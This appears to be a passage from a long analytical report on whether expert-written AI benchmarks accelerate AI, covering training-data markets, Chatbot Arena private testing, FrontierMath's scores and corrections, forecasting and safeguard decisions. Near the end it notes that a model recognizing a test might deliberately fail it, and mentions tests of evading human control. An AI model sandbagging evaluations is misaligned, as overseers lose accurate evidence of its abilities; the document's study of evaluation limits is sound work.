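A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down in detail what good work looks like, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis is good. Mercor says about 30,000 of these professionals work on its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for grading other answers. Each task took hours. One worker,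 whom the article calls Katya, never learned whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she joined.

Pay for scarce expertise can be high. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Developers also make their own tasks. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi had AI agents build simulated workplaces with documents and software, then write professional tasks to suit them. Other agents reviewed the results. This produced thousands of environments for reinforcement learning.

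Compared with all this, one volunteer's question adds very little. Even at an attorney's $400 an hour, the half hour that GPQA allowed for writing a question would cost $200, plus checking. A question can't speed up a developer by more than the time it would take to get a substitute, and finding $200 wouldn't delay any leading developer. The small experiments also suggest that individual problems are easy to replace. If 1,389 problems do as well as 8,523, then most of the 8,523 were dispensable, and Wang and colleagues got large gains from nearly every problem they tried on its own. A whole benchmark costs more, but even the fees for FrontierMath were small for a company like OpenAI.

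This section covers only training on the problems. A developer may benefit more from using a benchmark's scores to choose between designs.

An expert who works for a data supplier probably speeds up AI more than a volunteer does, because the supplier sells the work specifically for training and may have several customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, one such supplier, is looking for clients among Chinese model developers. The founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, as Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denies that the company is helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

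### When a rare specialism counts

The argument from cost depends on a developer being able to find someone else, which is less certain in a field with a few dozen experts, most of whom have no interest in the work.

Public benchmarks barely cover many fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks that make up 923 American occupations. Only 208 occupations had even one task with five or more benchmark questions. These included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor makes money by filling such gaps, and its map leaves out the private data that developers have already bought, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

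An obscure subject doesn't automatically make good training material. In experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, reinforcement learning failed in a setting that made up 0.1 percent or less of the model's earlier training data, but worked once the share reached 1 percent. That data totaled 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 1 percent was 100 million tokens, far more than any expert could write. Models in everyday use may need a much smaller share, but if a model's earlier training data contained almost nothing on a subject, a handful of problems probably won't make up for it.

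One expert's contribution is likely to matter most in a subject that models have been trained on but few people can write checkable problems for. Modular representation theory, the subject of Cesare Ardito's questions, fits this description fairly well. o1 solved some of his questions but not all, so they were about as hard as training problems should be. But a model that improves at the subject mostly helps the few people who work on it.

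A specialist can have more influence by supplying something a developer can reuse. Xiaomi's agents, for example, generated many new tasks from common professional ones. An expert who writes a reliable checking program for work that nobody could grade automatically before might make thousands of training tasks possible, compared with one from a single question. The subject also matters. An expert worried about acceleration has more reason to hesitate over a checker for machine learning experiments, which could help a model get better at building its successor, than over a question about hummingbirds.

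## Whether benchmarks direct what developers improve

A developer can keep a benchmark out of its training data and still benefit a lot from using it as a development metric. The benefit depends on how often the developer can run the benchmark and whether it would have made the same choices using only its other tests.

### Twenty designs and 300 problems

Suppose a team has 20 designs for its next model, which differ in the mix of training data or the training method. It trains a small, cheap version of each and runs all 20 on a benchmark of 300 problems. Each version solves about half. A score on a limited number of problems is partly luck, and the standard error measures how much:

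standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/300) = 0.029

Here *p* is the share of problems a version solves and *n* is the number of problems. The standard error is therefore 2.9 percentage points.

If all 20 designs were equally good, picking the top scorer would not give the team a better model. Its score would still be about 5.4 points too high, because the largest of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean.

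Now suppose the designs really do differ, and that their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team keeps the top scorer, it can expect to gain

real gain = 1.87 × *s*²/√(*s*² + *e*²)

over the average design, where *s* is the spread of the true scores and *e* is the standard error. This comes to 4.0 points. The winner will look 7.8 points better than average, so about half the apparent gain is luck, but the other half is real and the team can repeat the exercise. Five rounds, each starting from the last winner and offering as much variety, would add around 20 points. A real team could do somewhat better, since every design faces the same problems and some of the luck cancels out.

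A developer that gets one outside score per release learns far less. Each release combines hundreds of decisions about data and training, and the developer can't tell from one score which of them helped. If the score shows that a rival is ahead in mathematics, the developer may assign more people to mathematics, but that is much vaguer guidance.

A benchmark is a poor way to compare designs while it is still as hard as FrontierMath was in 2024. If an ordinary design solved 2 percent of the 300 problems, a design that was 50 percent better would solve nine instead of six, and luck could easily produce that difference.

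### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers do use benchmark results to choose between models. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. Google had tested ten. The Arena did not require developers to publish the ratings of variants they dropped.

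It is unclear how much this inflated ratings. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both be right, since testing more variants should help more. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had simply assumed how widely ratings vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking toward zero as new users vote. On the Arena's scale, a model wins about 52 percent of contests against a model rated 11 points lower, and 64 percent against one rated 100 points lower.

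LMArena's simulation, described in *Feedback on Figure 7*, used identical submissions, as in the example above of a team with 20 equally good designs. Developers normally test variants that differ. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a model from the AI company Cohere, the ratings differed by 38 points, although their margins of error overlapped. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

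LMArena doesn't dispute that developers use the Arena to choose between variants. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if private testing helps models suit people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". It also holds that only a substantially better model can get a meaningfully higher rating. If that's right, the public's votes have been helping companies build better models. If the critics are right, Meta mostly got an inflated score, which is less troubling for anyone worried about acceleration.

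Singh and colleagues also trained a Cohere model three times for the same number of steps, changing only the share of examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with an AI model as judge. The model won 23.5 percent of the comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9 percent when trained with 70 percent Arena data. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent, so they concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena.

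LMArena correctly replied that an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts are not the Arena. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model can get better at answering ordinary users without learning more academic facts. But the experiment shows that a developer can improve a model a lot on one kind of test without improving it on another. Singh and colleagues add that a developer can benefit from the prompts without training on them, by using them to decide how much of each kind of training data to include.

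### From photographs to bug reports

ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, is the classic example of a benchmark that changed a whole field. Researchers competed every year to classify its images. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and within a few years most of computer vision had switched to neural networks. The contest wasn't the only cause, because ImageNet also supplied over a million training images and the winners relied on graphics chips that had recently become powerful enough.

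SWE-bench has had a similar influence on coding agents. Its makers, most of them at Princeton, released it in 2023 with 2,294 tasks taken from bug reports in public software projects. The model gets the code and the bug report, and the project's own tests check its fix. Researchers soon used the same method on other projects to create training tasks. SWE-Gym has 2,438 such tasks, and SWE-smith, by a team that included several of SWE-bench's makers, has about 50,000.

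These training sets are better evidence of influence than the Arena's ratings, because they copy SWE-bench's format and their makers measured success by SWE-bench scores. A developer could leave all 2,294 original tasks out of training and still train on thousands like them. But companies had strong commercial reasons to build coding agents and would surely have found another way to produce training tasks. SWE-bench probably had more influence on which coding skills they worked on first than on whether they worked on coding at all.

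### The grants and the agents

Benchmark funding can also support people who build agents. Open Philanthropy later funded several of them through the call for proposals that Cotra had surveyed her colleagues about. It gave $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of the makers of SWE-bench. It gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web-based office tasks, and $739,866 to Berkeley for Koushik Sen's team. It also gave $397,350 for Matthew Kenney to test whether agents can speed up AI research. The four grants total about $2.7 million.

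Narasimhan's group released SWE-agent in 2024, a free program that lets a language model browse and edit a codebase. With it, GPT-4 solved 12.5 percent of SWE-bench, compared with a previous best of 3.8 percent. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which develops an open-source coding agent called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. His group also produced TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a small software firm and closely matches the grant's description. In its first tests, run with OpenHands, the best model completed about a quarter of the tasks. Sen and collaborators later released R2E-Gym, a set of more than 8,000 coding tasks for training agents.

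These grants' descriptions mention only benchmarks, so the money may not have paid for SWE-agent, OpenHands or R2E-Gym. But the same people worked on both the benchmarks and these projects, and a researcher needs a reasonably good agent to find out what a model can do.

Open Philanthropy had expected this. Its presentation of the call, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, ruled out projects to build more capable agents. In the accompanying webinar, its staff said they expected applicants to put some work into a good agent but most of their effort into measurement. The slides also address the worry about acceleration. Grantees could keep some benchmarks private, and the presenter, like Cotra, expected the benefits of most benchmarks to outweigh the harm.

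The first answer did little for SWE-bench or TheAgentCompany, because both are public. The call's own criteria also made the benchmarks more useful to developers. According to the slides, tests should be cheap to run and objectively graded, with little random variation and scores that rise gradually instead of jumping. Both a government that wants early warning and a team choosing between 20 designs need a test like that. Random variation is the *e* in the formula above, and gradually rising scores make differences between designs measurable in small models.

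The $2.7 million probably mattered more in 2023 than it would now. So few people were working on agents then that a handful of well-funded academic groups could make a visible difference.

### FrontierMath from 2 percent to 94

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, none of the six leading models it tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 percent. By September 2026 the top score was 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. This rise looks like strong evidence to someone who fears that good benchmarks speed up AI.

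Part of the rise came from repairs to the benchmark. At launch, Epoch AI estimated from a second review that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42 percent. If every error made the answer key wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58 percent on the old version. The last column of the table rescales the earlier scores on that assumption, which probably overcorrects them.

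| Date | Model | Reported score | Share of sound problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | Under 4% |
| December 2024 | o3, according to OpenAI | 25% | 43% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | About 50% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Best model, after the correction | 94% | 94% |

The improvement during 2026 could therefore have been much smaller than it appeared. The jump in December 2024 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's announcement included a second o3 score of 10 percent or less, and Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score.

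Percentages also make steady progress look uneven. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out Epoch's method for combining benchmarks, rates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. On a standard S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 10 percent takes as much improvement in ability as going from 30 to 70. A benchmark can therefore seem to be solved suddenly even when models have been improving at a steady rate.

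Even a real leap wouldn't show that FrontierMath caused it. The rise coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which did better on many mathematics tests. Claude Fable 5 also led on the corrected version at its release, although Anthropic has only the dozen public problems. So a developer could get the top score without using FrontierMath as a development metric. It could still have worked harder on mathematics because it wanted a high score on a famous benchmark, with or without access to the answers.

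The results for GPT-6 Astra don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, but the model solved 3 percent of the problems in the first run of Epoch's Erdős benchmark. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI improved its model mainly on the kind of problem it owned, because a model developed without FrontierMath would also do much worse on the Erdős problems. Those problems were unsolved, and Epoch AI required a formal proof on a budget of $300 per problem.

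### Developers' own tests

The main counterargument is that companies already have plenty of benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documents, reports that Anthropic tracks capability with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A developer with that many tests can compare its 20 designs without help from outside experts.

The earlier formula can be used to estimate how well an internal test substitutes for the experts' benchmark. Suppose the team can't run the experts' benchmark and chooses by an internal test. If the two tests are equally noisy and the designs' true scores on them have a correlation of *r*, the team gets *r* times the gain it would have had with the experts' benchmark. With a correlation of 0.8, it would gain 3.2 points on the experts' benchmark instead of 4.0. If the internal test has 3,000 problems instead of 300, its standard error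 falls to 0.9 points and the gain rises to 4.3. A large internal test can therefore be better than the experts' benchmark for choosing designs that do well on that benchmark.

This reply is strong when the correlation is high, as it plausibly is for another set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. It's weaker for a skill that a company has no way to test. Companies do seem to value outside tests. Meta has plenty of internal tests but still entered 27 variants in the Arena, and OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems. Perhaps they mainly wanted scores to advertise, since an internal benchmark can't show customers that one company's model beats another's. Singh and colleagues note that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can influence which version a developer releases.

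Outside benchmarks can also replace one another. If FrontierMath had never existed, a developer that wanted a score on a well-known mathematics benchmark would have chosen a different one.

### Why scores rise together

The reply about internal tests therefore depends on how closely different skills are correlated. Epoch AI ranked models on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

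These figures overstate how well one test can substitute for another. Some of the benchmarks have scores for models released years apart, and nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. The 20 designs on a team's shortlist are much more alike, so the correlation between two tests' scores for them could be far lower than 0.73.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for the pattern, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, models have one underlying ability, and a developer that raises it improves its models at everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

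Epoch looked for differences using principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues had used to give each model a capability score. The first component, which resembles general ability, captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

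Companies' strengths still differ. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. But the two models' overall scores are close, at 166 and 164, so even these differences are modest.

Other evidence favors the deep world. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that models had improved at puzzles from a game it did not name, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. On a test of building large programs, models also did nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks, though coding in obscure languages is still fairly close to ordinary coding. Epoch considers the question open.

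If almost any good test would lead developers to the same designs, an expert who contributes to one more benchmark adds little. If developers' choices depend more on which benchmarks exist, a benchmark in a neglected field could attract work that nobody would otherwise have done, but it would speed up only that field. Mathematicians who hope to steer AI toward their favorite problems are assuming something like the second case. The truth is probably in between. Developers spend large sums on specialized training data, which suggests that they don't expect general progress to be enough.

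### How to test for a causal effect

Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained them for, to see whether the scores still track general capability. This could help show whether that link depends on what developers choose to train for, but testing directly whether benchmarks cause progress would require an experiment.

Researchers could choose 20 narrow subjects that no existing benchmark covers and commission 100 secret problems in each. They would then publish and promote a separate benchmark for each of ten subjects, chosen at random. For two years they would test each new model on the secret problems in all 20. If benchmarks direct effort, scores should rise faster in the ten subjects with a public benchmark. Only the secret problems would count, so memorized answers to the public ones couldn't produce the difference.

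At FrontierMath's rates of $300 to $1,000 per problem, the 2,000 secret problems would cost $600,000 to $2 million, less than the four Open Philanthropy grants. The study would detect only large effects. If true gains varied between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. A benchmark would have to add roughly 11 points for the researchers to confidently distinguish its effect from chance.

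The experiment would also miss any progress that spread to all 20 subjects. If a benchmark in one subject led a developer to build a generally better model, scores would rise in the comparison subjects too, and the difference between the groups would understate the benchmarks' effect. If all progress spread equally to every subject, there would be no difference between the groups, however much the benchmarks had sped up AI.

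FrontierMath allows an easier comparison, because OpenAI has had most of the answers and its rivals haven't. Someone could compare OpenAI's lead on FrontierMath with its lead on similar problems that no company has seen, before and after OpenAI got access. If the lead grew only on FrontierMath, that would suggest OpenAI had tuned its models to it. If the lead grew on both, FrontierMath might have helped OpenAI choose better designs, but OpenAI may also have commissioned the problems because it had already decided to focus on mathematics.

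Developers' records would be more informative. An auditor with access to a company's experiment logs could count how often the company chose between two designs based on a benchmark score, and check whether its other tests supported the same choice.

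## What public scores have changed outside the companies

The benefits of benchmarks should be easier to trace than their effect on developers' choices, because governments and forecasters publish much of what they do and companies announce new safeguards. Christiano's case for measurement depends on someone having acted differently because of a score.

### A test to change both sides' minds

When Open Philanthropy called for agent benchmarks in November 2023, it wanted tests that could change experts' minds. High scores should make an expert who thought AI was overhyped much more open to the idea that it could soon automate important professions or cause a catastrophe, while low scores should make an expert who feared an imminent catastrophe worry less for the time being. Policymakers could then base safety rules on a scientific consensus.

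The foundation thought existing benchmarks couldn't do this. Most consisted of self-contained questions. Others had agents play games or look up simple facts online, and even a perfect score would leave people arguing about what it meant. In its call, the foundation asked for tasks from real professions, the hardest of which should take a specialist a few hours or more. It cited a suggestion to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. Tasks could be expensive to run and graded subjectively if that made them more realistic. The program paid out $25 million in grants before it closed in July 2024.

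An experiment earlier in 2023 had already shown that it is hard to change these people's minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and half of those who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI was getting after GPT-4's release.

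The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. Questions about progress in many ordinary AI capabilities did poorly. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

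### Why both sides must expect different scores

Such small effects have a mathematical reason. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent, a gap of 19 points. The table shows what each might believe after an AI model takes a test, first if they agree beforehand on its chance of passing and then if they don't.

| Chance of a pass, according to the worried expert and the skeptic | Worried expert's estimate after a pass or a fail | Skeptic's estimate after a pass or a fail | Gap after a pass or a fail |
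|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 28% or 12% | 1.5% or 0.5% | 26.5 or 11.5 points |
| 80% and 20% | 22% or 12% | 4.2% or 0.2% | 17.8 or 11.8 points |

If someone reasons consistently, their current estimate equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. In the first row, the two experts assign the same probabilities to the results, so the gap between their estimates stays at 19 points on average, although a pass widens it. In the second row, they expect different results, and either result narrows the gap.

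A benchmark is likely to bring two camps together only if they predict different scores. Open Philanthropy noted that in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, people in both camps broadly agreed about how fast benchmark scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first questions to come due, the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. An onlooker therefore couldn't use the results to decide which camp to trust.

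A laboratory trial came closer to the funding call's goal. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had AI models from mid-2025. Beforehand, the median superforecaster expected 16 percent of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40 percent. In fact, 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then fell into a much narrower range.

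This fits the second row of the table, since the forecasters had disagreed about the result. But they had seen one another's predictions, which can produce agreement without new evidence. The trial was also much more elaborate than a benchmark, because it measured what people could do with a model's help.

### From a test to a safeguard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but put only Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. These include tighter controls on what the model will say about weapons and better security against theft. Anthropic later explained that Opus 4 had done so well on its evaluations that the company could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with a basic scientific education develop weapons.

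The evaluations included virology problems, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research questions. Open Philanthropy had funded LAB-Bench through its 2023 call, so a grant for an expert-written benchmark contributed to a decision about safeguards. Its contribution may have been small, because LAB-Bench was one of about ten kinds of test. An earlier Claude model had also already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, according to *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a later call for proposals from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving.

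Without the tests, Anthropic would still have known that Opus 4 was its most advanced model and had its staff's impressions of it. It might have added the protections anyway. The tests gave it a reason to treat two models released on the same day differently.

But Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model needs the stricter protections if it reaches a certain level of capability, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below that level. Read literally, this rule would have required ASL-3 for both models if Anthropic had tested neither, so the tests' only effect would have been to exempt Sonnet 4. In practice, a company without tests might never have adopted such a rule.

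Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new Claude model. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company did not know for sure that the model was risky but thought it "close enough that we can't rule it out". OpenAI also activated safeguards for its ChatGPT agent as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

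So two developers added safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. The tests contributed by making it harder to say that the models were safe. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic got from its results to its conclusion, and whether such evaluations measure the risk of an amateur making a bioweapon at all. A company can reasonably take precautions on weak evidence, but such evidence would be a poor reason to exempt a model from them.

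Governments have used expert-built tests too. The UK and US AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on LAB-Bench and Cybench before release. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity competition problems that the 2023 call also funded. Without independent tests, officials would have depended more on the developers' own results. The testing is evidence that governments were better informed, but not that they acted differently.

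### A warning that arrived early

The Virology Capabilities Test shows that a dramatic score can change very little. AI Frontiers reports in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* that 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 questions about laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts it was compared with, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

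For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test. Most of them didn't expect AI to do that before 2030. They didn't yet know that o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

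If they meant what they said, their estimates should now be five times as high. Nobody seems to have asked the same people again. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters some months after o3's score came out, the median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. That survey covered a different mix of people, including 30 superforecasters, and some of them may not have known about o3's result. Even so, it suggests that experts overestimate how much a benchmark score will alarm them.

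The experts may have been right not to be alarmed. Answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than fixing them at the bench, as Active Site's novices found. But a government that had planned to act once experts raised their estimates would not yet have acted.

### What forecasters learned from the scores

Forecasts are a useful check on public understanding because they can eventually be compared with what happened. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

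Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath make his error look larger than it was. Rescaled to only the sound problems, his forecast of 32 percent would be at most about 55 percent, so he was off by at least 39 points rather than 62. His forecast was still much too low, because AI passed 32 percent on the uncorrected problems a year earlier than he predicted.

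People can learn from benchmark scores and still make wrong forecasts, because a score describes a model that already exists, and predicting the next one requires a view about the trend. Todd and the other forecasters could all see the scores, and Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2 to 4 percent could take as much progress as going from 10 to 20. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate, so the scores did eventually help him.

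People who followed AI closely could do better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, took a forecasting survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
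| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. It was higher than the figure Todd chose months later, even though his was for a date a year after theirs. So the published scores were enough for a good forecast, at least for people who already expected AI to improve quickly.

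The last two rows are less encouraging. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. After a year of rising scores, only a few Americans thought AI was the country's biggest problem. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk to "high" that year, which it did. Predicting the scores well didn't help them much in predicting the consequences.

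Some experts also discounted the benchmarks too heavily. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November Levent Alpöge used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he suspected that solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, was very different from finding new ideas. FrontierMath scores turned out to be a better guide to AI's ability to do mathematical research than he had thought.

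The forecasts suggest that outsiders needed benchmarks to judge AI progress, but that public scores did not give them enough information. Without FrontierMath, Todd could not have discovered so precisely that his forecast was too slow. But if outsiders could have learned most of what insiders knew from public scores, company leaders' forecasts should not have been so much more accurate than everyone else's. The leaders may know things that no benchmark reveals, such as how their unreleased models perform, or they may always be optimistic and have happened to be nearly right this time.

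### When a low score reassures people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought there was a good chance that tests would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even if they measured the right things, he doubted that anyone could do much about the results. His full reply, in which he answered "no idea", appears in Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*.

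*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the technical argument that a model that completes a task can clearly do it, while a failure may only mean that the testers haven't found the right way to use the model. In the paper's best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one kind in a published test. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A government that had relied on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless.

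Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that a capability is absent. This is a serious problem for the 2023 funding call, which relied on low scores to reassure worried experts. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the testers are. If a model has a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous skill, and it fails a test that would reveal the skill 60 percent of the time, the chance drops to 29 percent. If the test would reveal the skill 95 percent of the time, the chance drops to 5 percent. But nobody knows which kind of test they have, and a model that recognizes a test might fail it on purpose.

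Active Site's trial could easily reassure people too much. With about 77 people in each group, the success rates of 6.6 and 5.2 percent correspond to roughly five people without AI and four with it. If AI had raised the success rate to 10 percent, a trial of this size would still have had four or fewer successes in the AI group about one time in ten. The trial also used models from mid-2025. After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that only 11 percent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so that number looks doubtful.

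Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this mistake by adding safeguards because they could not rule out the danger. Under such a rule, an inconclusive result leads to more caution, which makes the test less likely to mislead. The rule doesn't help if a model clearly passes the test but is dangerous in a way nobody thought to check.

### Acting on bad news

Soares also argued that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found something truly dangerous. He expected developers either to carry on anyway or to realize they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He wanted people to start working immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities and on other approaches to AI that would not need to compete with ever larger models.

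The Claude Opus 4 decision only partly answers Soares. Anthropic had a plan and followed it, but the plan was to release the model with better protections, and Soares was thinking of models too dangerous to release even with those. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that paid for the benchmarks, also worried in its 2025 call that evaluation was not mature enough for the role that governments and companies expected it to play. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, and it thought existing tests did not meet that standard.

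Soares saw one good use for tests, helping people set limits on capabilities and check that developers obey them, but he didn't expect anyone to use them that way. In 2026 several politicians proposed something close to this. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, though none is law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to stop risky training.

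These proposals are the best reply to Soares, because a government can't enforce a limit that it has no way to measure. A critic of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* drew a comparison with medicines, arguing that American regulators gained the power to demand proof that drugs were safe and effective only in 1962, after a disaster, and that earlier rules had made this possible. If an AI disaster or a change of government creates a similar opportunity, legislators will need tests that already work.

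A law could still repeat the mistake that Barnett and Thiergart warn about by allowing every model until a test proves danger. Such a law would act at the last possible moment, or too late if the test misses something. A law could instead copy Anthropic's rule and restrict a model when tests can't rule out danger, but developers would then have a strong reason to prefer easy tests.

Few existing benchmarks would be suitable for such a law. A question about a hummingbird's tendons, for example, would not help anyone decide whether to block a model. Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer, in areas such as breaking into computer systems and evading human control. AI research was first on its list. Steiner thought a benchmark for that skill would help the people building the next model more than a benchmark for any other.

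## Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity

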